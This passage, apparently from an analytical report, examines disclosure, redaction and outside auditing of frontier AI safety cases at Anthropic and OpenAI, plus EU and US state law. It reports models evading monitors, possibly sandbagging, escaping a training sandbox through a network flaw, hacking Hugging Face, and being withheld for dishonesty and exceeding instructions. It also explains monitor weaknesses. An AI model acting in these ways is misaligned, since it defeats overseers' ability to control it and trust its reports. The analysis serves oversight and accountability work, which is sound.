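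Version 3.4 introduced the duty to disclose every redaction, although Anthropic says its previous Risk Report already met that standard. The same version reduced access inside the company, where all staff with regular clearance had previously been entitled to the full text. Anthropic gives its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. Fewer employees can now tell whether the public version leaves out too much, and the policy relies on them to object if it does.

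Disclosing that a redaction exists may tell readers very little. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", without giving its subject. It sits between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Barrett and colleagues would also want to know what part the missing evidence plays in the argument.

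### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must commission an external review in either of two situations:

(the report covers a highly capable model, and is significantly redacted), or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

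A report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers of only the public version unable to meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. This definition suits an assumption-disclosure rule because it depends on what the reader can no longer check rather than how many lines are missing.

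But the rule requires a review only when both conditions are met, so Anthropic can heavily redact a report on a less capable model without commissioning one. The first condition has also been hard to define. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. It now says the threshold would not be crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. Still, a company in that position would be relying on AI for much of its research, and the rule would not require an outside review.

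The trust can close this gap. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, from 29 April 2026, gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers, and required Anthropic to brief it regularly. The trust can ask for a review of a whole report or a section, and the review can be public or private. A private review could satisfy the trustees without informing the public.

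Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic and good reasons to be candid. A group whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like Anthropic would not qualify. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report, so the reviewers may be commenting on a decision already made. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

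The published review must cover whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, which key claims the reviewer disputes and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. It must also assess the redactions without revealing the redacted content. Reviewers may criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct, but may not disclose confidential details such as the model's architecture, cost or size.

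Passages that Anthropic redacts are therefore held for audit once a review is compulsory. The duty to hold a review comes from a policy that Anthropic's board can change after consulting the trust, more easily than a statute would be changed. Anthropic covers its statutory duties in separate documents, and its September 2026 pledge to admit embedded outside evaluators is also separate from these rules.

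### METR's reviews

METR started reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before these rules existed. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and found the redactions "justified on balance".

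*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that one matter "became clear only in response to questions from METR", and that the work sped up some changes in Anthropic's practices. METR also interviewed an employee to verify many of the report's claims. The same commentary notes that Anthropic marked which of its beliefs rested on redacted evidence, so readers who did not trust METR to check those beliefs could give them less weight.

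In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the full text. It counted five redactions, each with a footnote, and assessed them with four questions that also appear in Anthropic's policy: how much Anthropic had cut, whether METR agreed with the stated reasons, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements. The last question does not cover a redacted passage that persuades the reviewer that Anthropic is right, even though the public still has to take the reviewer's word for it.

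METR was more critical in May 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February Risk Report's section on automated research and development. METR could draw on evidence from its March review, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR objected to the argument, and a rule that applies only when a report is heavily redacted would not have required anyone to look for that kind of problem.

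METR published two versions of this review, one of the original report and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) promised another version if the changes Anthropic actually published affected its opinions, and explained the differences between the first two in an appendix. Readers can therefore see what changed during the review, which they could not if METR had commented privately on a draft and then endorsed the final text.

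METR gave companies more freedom in a separate pilot of several developers, including Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that participants could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and that METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company approved its non-public material for the report, it could also withdraw without anyone being told. METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed for robust accountability. Anthropic's own rule that every redaction must leave a visible mark is better in this respect.

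### The case for Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers only this model and only the threat that it might act on its own in ways that make a later disaster more likely. The model could, for example, alter the results of safety research, plant weaknesses in code or tamper with the data used to train its successors.

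Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considers Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also more capable, and its staff use it with less supervision. Anthropic also reports errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It does not think these errors are dangerous at this level of capability, but would consider them unacceptable with more capable models.

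Anthropic estimates how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt something harmful, and then how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It accepts that the model may be able to do everything the harmful plans require if it is unwatched and can keep trying, but claims that the model could not reliably do these things in secret. This inability claim is much narrower than Google DeepMind's, and it rests on several assumptions that Anthropic states openly.

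One assumption is that complicated plans would show up in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish this text in training, because that could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning. A technical error broke this rule in about 8% of the training episodes that used reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anthropic does not know how much difference this made, and says it could have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. A reader who knew about the rule but not the error would have trusted the evidence from chains of thought too much.

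Anthropic also assumes that the model is bad at keeping secrets. In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic calls the rate low in absolute terms but cannot rule out that the model did badly on purpose. It also warns that the tests do not closely match the harms it is worried about.

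Monitoring rests partly on the assumption that the model does not know the monitor's weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the main monitoring system, and the best strategy got past it almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit weaknesses it has not been told about, and admits that its safeguards rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". A future model's training data might describe a weakness, and the assumption would then fail even if nobody had changed the monitor.

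The report also contains an assumption about numbers that readers can check. Anthropic expects that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitors a second chance. It supposes that the model decides independently at each of n good opportunities, and attacks at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, 1/n. The chance of exactly one attack is then

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

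which approaches 37% as n grows. Anthropic correctly concludes that the other outcomes, no attack or at least two, have a combined chance of about 63%. But no attack at all accounts for 37 of those 63 percentage points. Only about 26 points are left for two or more attacks, so the chance of a second attack, given that there has been a first, is 26/63, or about 42%. Anthropic's claim would hold if the model attacked more often than this, but a model that attacked very rarely would most likely do it only once. Publishing the formula and the independence assumption did no harm, and it lets outsiders see that the calculation does not establish the claim.

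### What Anthropic cut

Anthropic gives two general reasons for the redactions in the Mythos Preview report: publishing the text would increase the risk of misuse, or the text is commercially sensitive and publishing it would not benefit the public enough to justify the commercial loss. Technical employees and an internal Stress-Testing Team could read the redacted text, and Anthropic said it would also show the text to some external reviewers. It asked all of these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

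Footnotes mark the redactions in the report. In the part that runs from background evidence to after-the-fact monitoring, seven footnotes cite intellectual property as the reason and one cites public safety. They appear at important points, including the argument from experience with earlier models and the discussion of whether audits catch misaligned models. Readers can see from a footnote where text is missing, but they can't tell from a phrase like "intellectual property protection" whether that text supports or weakens the claim beside it.

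In the passage on the monitor's weaknesses, Anthropic says it withheld details to keep them out of future search results and training data. This reason would rarely arise in other industries, because the concern is that the next model will read the details. But the footnote to the same paragraph gives the reason as intellectual property. Anthropic may have cut two different things, or the footnote may give the wrong reason, and only someone with the full text can tell. The public still learns the assumption that the model will not find the weaknesses, and it seems right to disclose that assumption while withholding the details.

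### The chance of catching a misaligned model

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, argued in July 2026 that the report relies on an untested assumption about how likely Anthropic's assessment was to catch a misaligned model. The assessment found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but that result is less reassuring the more likely a model with such goals was to pass.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the assessment there is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned (the prior), that the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, and that an aligned model always passes. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be misaligned and 5 of those would slip through, along with all 950 aligned models. The chance that a model that passed is misaligned is 5/955, or about 0.5%. In general, with prior p and detection rate d, it is

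p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Prior | Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 11.1% |

If the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, five times as many misaligned models get through, so the result is about five times as high. Raising the prior from 5% to 20% increases the result by nearly as much. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, points out that estimates of this kind depend heavily on the prior. Two people who agree completely about the quality of Anthropic's audits could still disagree about the risk by a factor of five. Anthropic gives its prior in words, largely by arguing that similar training has not produced coherently misaligned models before. It gives this argument less weight than in earlier reports because Mythos Preview is a large step up in ability.

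Anthropic has partly tested the detection rate by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its auditing methods caught them. In most of these exercises, they did. In one, an automated audit found 7 of 10 models that Anthropic had instructed to behave oddly. The most recent exercise used a model that misbehaved only under particular conditions. The audit missed it, although Anthropic's separate monitoring caught the behaviour. All the earlier exercises described in the report used models weaker than Mythos Preview, and only one of them involved great effort to make the misalignment hard to find. These results are evidence about the methods, but they don't give a detection rate for a more capable model that is trying to hide its misalignment.

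Anthropic admits that when it first used Mythos Preview internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Everyday use by staff revealed the most worrying behaviour, reckless attempts to get round obstacles, which the planned tests had not. Anthropic relies on monitored everyday use because a model has no reason to treat real work as a test. But staff rarely put the model in the extreme situations where hidden goals might matter most.

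The detection rate also varies with the kind of misalignment. Anthropic thinks its audits are better at catching a model that has bad goals nearly all the time than one that has them only in rare circumstances. Suppose, again for illustration, that the 5% prior consists of a 1% chance of the first kind, which the audit catches 90% of the time, and a 4% chance of the second, which it catches 30% of the time. If the model passes the audit, the chance that it is misaligned is about 3%, nearly all of it from the second kind. Anthropic considers this kind less dangerous and relies more on monitoring to catch it. A reader given only a single detection rate could not tell how much of the safety case depends on monitoring.

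Before Pan's criticism, Anthropic had said it was "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview could not keep secrets well enough to evade the assessment. Anthropic could publish ranges for the detection rate and the prior without revealing any test or weakness. Readers would then know whether "moderately confident" means 90% or slightly more than 50%.

Anthropic expresses the same moderate confidence that its monitoring would catch most harmful plans, and for much the same reason, that the model is bad at acting covertly. If the model is better at hiding than Anthropic thinks, both parts of the argument weaken. Assume a 5% prior that the model is misaligned, and that every misaligned model makes an attempt. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 50%, and the share of undetected attempts that succeed rose from 10% to 50%, the risk would rise from about 0.05% to 1.3%, roughly 25 times as much.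 Version 3.4 of the policy lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers by subject. A reviewer who saw only the alignment section, or only the monitoring section, would find one moderately uncertain assumption and might not realise that the other section also depends on it.

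## OpenAI's training safety cases and the outside assessors

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines dated 28 September 2026, would make structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly write their safety arguments later, about models they have already trained.

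A model can do damage before release, because it practises with real tools on real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the network's address look-up system to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety case written for release would have come too late to address either incident.

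OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A training run could therefore go ahead with documentation that falls short of a full safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that six weeks later OpenAI said every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an "approved safety case". An outsider would have to read one of these cases to learn whether the standard had risen quickly or the term had come to include lighter documents.

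### What the case covers

The three parts of the guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational rules, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the technical safeguards. Developers should clean the training tasks so that the model is not rewarded for cheating, and track whether it recognises when it is being tested. They should attack their sandboxes (the sealed environments where the model practises) using saved copies of the model from the same kind of run. They should also monitor the model live, with alerts that call a person and can pause the run.

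Each of these safeguards depends on an assumption the developer has to make. The assumptions below are inferred from the safeguards and are not OpenAI's own list.

| Safeguard | What the case would have to assume | What OpenAI could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Automated graders never see the model's chain of thought, so training does not teach it to hide its reasoning | The reasoning it writes down still shows what it intends | The assumption, and how often monitors can read intentions correctly |
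| Saved copies of the model try to escape the sandbox | A later, more capable copy will not find a way out that earlier copies missed | The assumption, and how much more training the model may have before a new test |
| Developers track whether the model notices tests | A model that does not mention a test has not noticed it | The assumption, and the level at which OpenAI would stop a run |
| Monitors raise alerts and pause the run | The alert and the pause both come before the damage | The share of bad actions the monitor catches and the time allowed for a response, but not the methods that evade it |

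The incident on 20 September was a failure of containment. OpenAI could have published its assumption that its training computers had no route to the internet, because this would not have helped an attacker. The details of the flaw could have helped an attacker until OpenAI fixed it.

### Approval and records

Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家) lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run are also accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account.

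Everyone with a veto works for the company, and three vetoes amount to little more than one if everyone relies on the same summary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who outlines the guidelines in his blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also like the board and technical staff to have vetoes. Linking managers' pay and promotion to incidents gives them a reason to be careful beforehand, but it could also tempt them to classify a borderline incident as minor.

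The guidelines also provide for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. Pre-mortems may be the most useful pages in the file for an auditor, because they record which assumptions the company's own experts doubted before they knew the outcome.

OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of what agents did in tamper-proof form, for example in storage where data can't be changed once written. This protects an investigation from accidental edits and from an agent altering the transcripts to hide what it did. The same protection would be valuable for the safety case, the dissents and the approvals. If staff can revise a safety case after an incident, nobody can be sure what they had assumed before it.

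A flaw in one model can also spread to others. OpenAI wants developers to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers, so that they can undo its influence. An assumption in one training run's safety case may therefore matter to the safety case for the next run, even if the two teams don't communicate.

### From training to deployment

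The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They do not cover the model's use inside OpenAI or by customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post dated 18 November 2026, covers the later stages. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when staff use it for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be sure the model is aligned. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

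When a model leaves research, its main safety assumption therefore stays the same but has to be stronger. During training, it may be enough to argue that the model is probably aligned and that the sandbox will hold if it isn't. An employee who gives the model access to Slack and the company's code can no longer rely much on the sandbox. Reviewers between stages would have to explain what new evidence justifies the change, and OpenAI has committed itself less firmly on who those reviewers are. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

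OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian law. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and to some internal uses, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Together, the three documents cover every stage, but a reader would have to piece together which assumptions apply to a given model in a given month.

OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds, as Raj explains. That time starts when Control Room receives the order to stop. The safety case depends on the total delay, which also includes the time it takes for a monitor to notice the problem and for someone or something to decide to intervene. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert within a set time, but OpenAI hasn't published that time.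 If it were 15 minutes (an invented figure), an unanswered alert could leave the model running for 15 minutes and 35 seconds, plus however long the monitor took to raise it.

### What has been published

By the start of December 2026, OpenAI had published its guidelines but apparently not a completed training safety case or a summary of the assumptions in one. The terms of outside access also suggest that these documents are internal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026), the non-profit research lab Transluce lists "safety case documentation" among the things its staff may read inside OpenAI under a negotiated agreement.

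OpenAI has said publicly that sandboxes alone cannot contain a highly capable model, that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. These are general policies for all runs, so the public can't tell from them how likely OpenAI thought an escape was in a particular run, or what would have made it stop the run. The guidelines also call for public disclosure after an incident, so the public may first learn of a key assumption after it has failed.

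OpenAI has the same reasons as Anthropic to withhold details that attackers or future models could use. But while the main disclosure is missing, outside assessors have to do more than check it. They have to find out what OpenAI assumed and tell the public as much of it as they can. For a training run, they would need:

- the safety case as it stood when managers approved it, with every later change and the reason for it;
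- the dissents, and the managers' answers to them;
- the complete store of transcripts, from which the assessors choose their own sample;
- the monitor's known misses, and a log of how long staff took to respond to each alert;
- a list of the other models that this one helped to train or grade;
- the residual risk, with the name of whoever accepted it;
- conversations with staff whom the assessors choose;
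- the right to publish each key assumption and say whether the evidence supports it, even if the evidence stays secret.

The last item matters most for disclosure, because an assessor with all the others could reach a sound verdict and still leave the public no better able to judge the next training run.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Assessors' reports differ in how much confidence they deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, using deep, secure access to non-public information. Depending on the level and subject of the audit, that access may include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of computing use and governance, and staff interviews.

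AAL-1 describes the best of what outside assessors already do. They see some non-public information, but much of it comes from the company's own account, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. A reader still has to trust that the company gave them accurate and complete information, and that what it does elsewhere would not change those conclusions. For example, an AAL-1 audit of a training run might confirm that a monitor works on the transcripts supplied without establishing that the monitor ran on every job.

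At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. They could check whether the monitor ran on every job and whether managers had overruled people who wanted full coverage. Readers must still rely on the company's word wherever the auditors had to, and must assume in particular that it did not deliberately deceive the auditors.

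AAL-3 auditors would take even less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. But according to Brundage and colleagues, only the top level could rule out significant deception, so a reader of an AAL-3 report would still have to accept some chance that the company had hidden something important.

At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception large enough to matter. The reader would then no longer have to trust the company's honesty, but would still have to trust the auditors' skill and independence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

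Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the few most advanced ones to aim for AAL-2 soon. They chose these levels largely because assessors can already perform AAL-1 audits, while nobody yet has the technical means or the organisation for AAL-3 or AAL-4. The most advanced developers should go further because the stakes rise with their models' capabilities. An AAL-1 audit is a poor fit for a training safety case, though, since much of that case concerns whether people across the company follow its procedures, so AAL-2 seems closer to the minimum for OpenAI.

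Audits also rest on assumptions. Brundage and colleagues say that each finding should state its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. An audit finished before the address look-up flaw came to light might have accepted that the training network was isolated. Under this rule, that conclusion would have expired on 20 September, and anyone who had read the conditions would have known it was no longer valid.

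### The pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Mowshowitz and three former OpenAI employees say he promised ongoing, "employee-like" access. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

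ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the auditor clause as a promise of "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by letting an outsider test its monitors for a week, without giving anyone unrestricted access to the company.

In October, Anthropic announced a deal to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing its own programme with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

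| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to, and may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitors | Narrower than METR's own proposal; the work on monitors had only preliminary agreement |
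| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training; six weeks from early December | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and no results on internal-only models may be published |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge. He seems right on both points. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. By early December, OpenAI could plausibly claim to be implementing the accord's auditor clause, but it had not yet met Altman's larger pledge, and the assessments had barely begun.

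Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) It objects that OpenAI approves members of the assessors' teams in many cases and can choose which employees they meet. Transluce says OpenAI may screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is hard to object to for people who will work beside unreleased models, provided OpenAI doesn't use it to exclude critics. Choosing the interviewees is more serious, because the employee who wrote a dissent may be the one an assessor most needs to meet.

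### What the assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can read it before publication and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say whether the removals affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI refused. The full text goes to the Safety and Security Committee.

These terms work well for checking a product already on sale, but much less well for a training safety case. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model in training is nearly always internal. Its staff could read the safety case, find that a key assumption was false and report this to the committee, but they could not tell the public unless the same fault appeared in a released model. Some models are never released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September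 because it was not honest enough about its actions and exceeded its instructions.

Apollo plans two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

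The confirmation rule prevents an assessor from publishing one engineer's mistaken recollection as fact. It also gives OpenAI control over facts that nobody wrote down, such as why a manager overruled a dissent. Apollo's right to report a refusal, like Anthropic's visible redactions, lets readers see that something was withheld.

For now, the documents behind OpenAI's training safety cases come close to being held for audit. Transluce has permission to read them for six weeks. It and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the terms. These reviews happen only while OpenAI consents to them, whereas Illinois has passed a law that makes audits compulsory.

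### The dismissals

Assessors who rely on conversations with staff also have to assume that staff will speak freely. A dispute at OpenAI has weakened that assumption. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Wang had co-led the safety cases programme and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

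Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ, includes his account and OpenAI's denial. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

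OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three say OpenAI never explained to them in writing what they had mishandled.

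Nobody outside the company can settle this on the published evidence. If the newspaper's account is right, the disagreement over Korbak and Balesni is more about what they shared with outsiders, and through which channels, than about whether they talked to them. The three also say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Whichever side is telling the truth, an employee who reads both accounts may well decide to say as little as possible to an assessor. Anthropic's instruction to share everything with METR except certain categories of information is a simple remedy, and the three asked OpenAI to state its own rules clearly.

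The dispute also involves the assumption, which most training safety cases will make, that a monitor can read the model's reasoning. The three had warned colleagues about possible new model designs that could be more capable but harder to monitor, and such a design could make the assumption false. That makes the assumption hard to separate from a trade secret, since OpenAI guards its designs closely and Anthropic withholds its own even from METR. A developer could still state publicly whether the model does important reasoning in a form people can't read, and publish measurements of how well monitors understand its reasoning. Competitors would learn something from that, but far less than from the design.

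### Numbers and money

In the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they reported had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Say a training run produces 10 million transcripts, and assessors read a random 3,000 and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad transcripts is r, the chance of finding none is

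(1 − r)^3000

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%. The assessors can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, which still allows for as many as 10,000 bad ones. If they recognise only half of the bad transcripts they read, the figure doubles to 20,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. A single escape can be enough to cause harm, and a clean sample provides little evidence about events that rare. Assessors do better to search where the safety case is weakest, and to do that they need to know its assumptions.

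There are also few organisations able to do this work. Brundage and colleagues call for auditing capacity to grow rapidly without losing quality, and consider this one of the main obstacles to auditing. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four assessors OpenAI chose, so the case for more audits comes partly from people who would conduct them. That is a reason to read the proposal with some care, although few others have enough experience to write it.

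Assessors who accept fees from the company they assess have a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and exploring other ways to pay auditors. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and desks. But even an unpaid assessor isn't fully independent if it hopes for deeper access next year, because it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it.

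Goodfire is a doubtful outside assessor for another reason. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings could well make training safer, but they would not replace an audit because they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI has since proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the plan, which would define those levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity over time to help establish a common measure, but the figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.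 OpenAI also did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might play.

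## What EU and US state law require to be published, filed and kept

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of the rules described so far, and each can change its own. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states have also imposed rules on developers. The EU asks for something close to a safety case, a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The states mostly ask developers to describe their procedures and summarise their results, and Illinois will also require large developers to hire an auditor every year.

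| Law | Published | Filed with an authority | Kept on file | Does it name assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the Model Report, where the public needs it for assessing or reducing the risk | The full Model Report, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards, for 10 years | Yes, but only assumptions about how people will use the model, and only in the filed report |
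| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a transparency report on each new model | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and incident reports | Whatever the developer redacts from published documents, for 5 years | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same two documents and, from 2028, a summary and redacted copy of each audit report | The same as in California, plus the redacted audit report and a statement about the company | Redacted passages for 5 years, and the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus 5 years | Not in its rules on frameworks, transparency reports and audits |

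The table leaves out New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote in March 2026 to follow California's law more closely.

### The report the EU regulator reads

The EU's duties come from its AI Act of 2024. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless considered the chapter the clearest account at the time of what the EU expected from frontier developers.

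A developer that signs must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The office gets the report unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks, meaning its potential for large-scale harm, are acceptable. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

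This second requirement can reveal key assumptions, though it doesn't use the word "assumption". A developer might write that its justification fails if jailbreaks succeed more than 5% of the time. The AI Office would then know that the developer assumes a rate of 5% or less. The developer must also update the report when one of these conditions is met. Google DeepMind's published case included no such condition.

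The European Commission uses the word "assumptions" only once in its list of what goes into a Model Report, where it asks for "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used". A developer would have to explain, for instance, whether it expects customers to supervise the model closely. The imaginary robotics company that tried to build on Google DeepMind's case needed this information. But the explanation goes to the AI Office, and the Code does not require the developer to pass it on to customers.

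A developer does not have to list the assumption that tests drew out the model's full ability, because that assumption is not about use. But the Code requires developers to leave a safety margin that allows for tests understating what the model can do and for people circumventing or switching off safeguards. Developers must also describe how testers tried to draw out the model's ability, and supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

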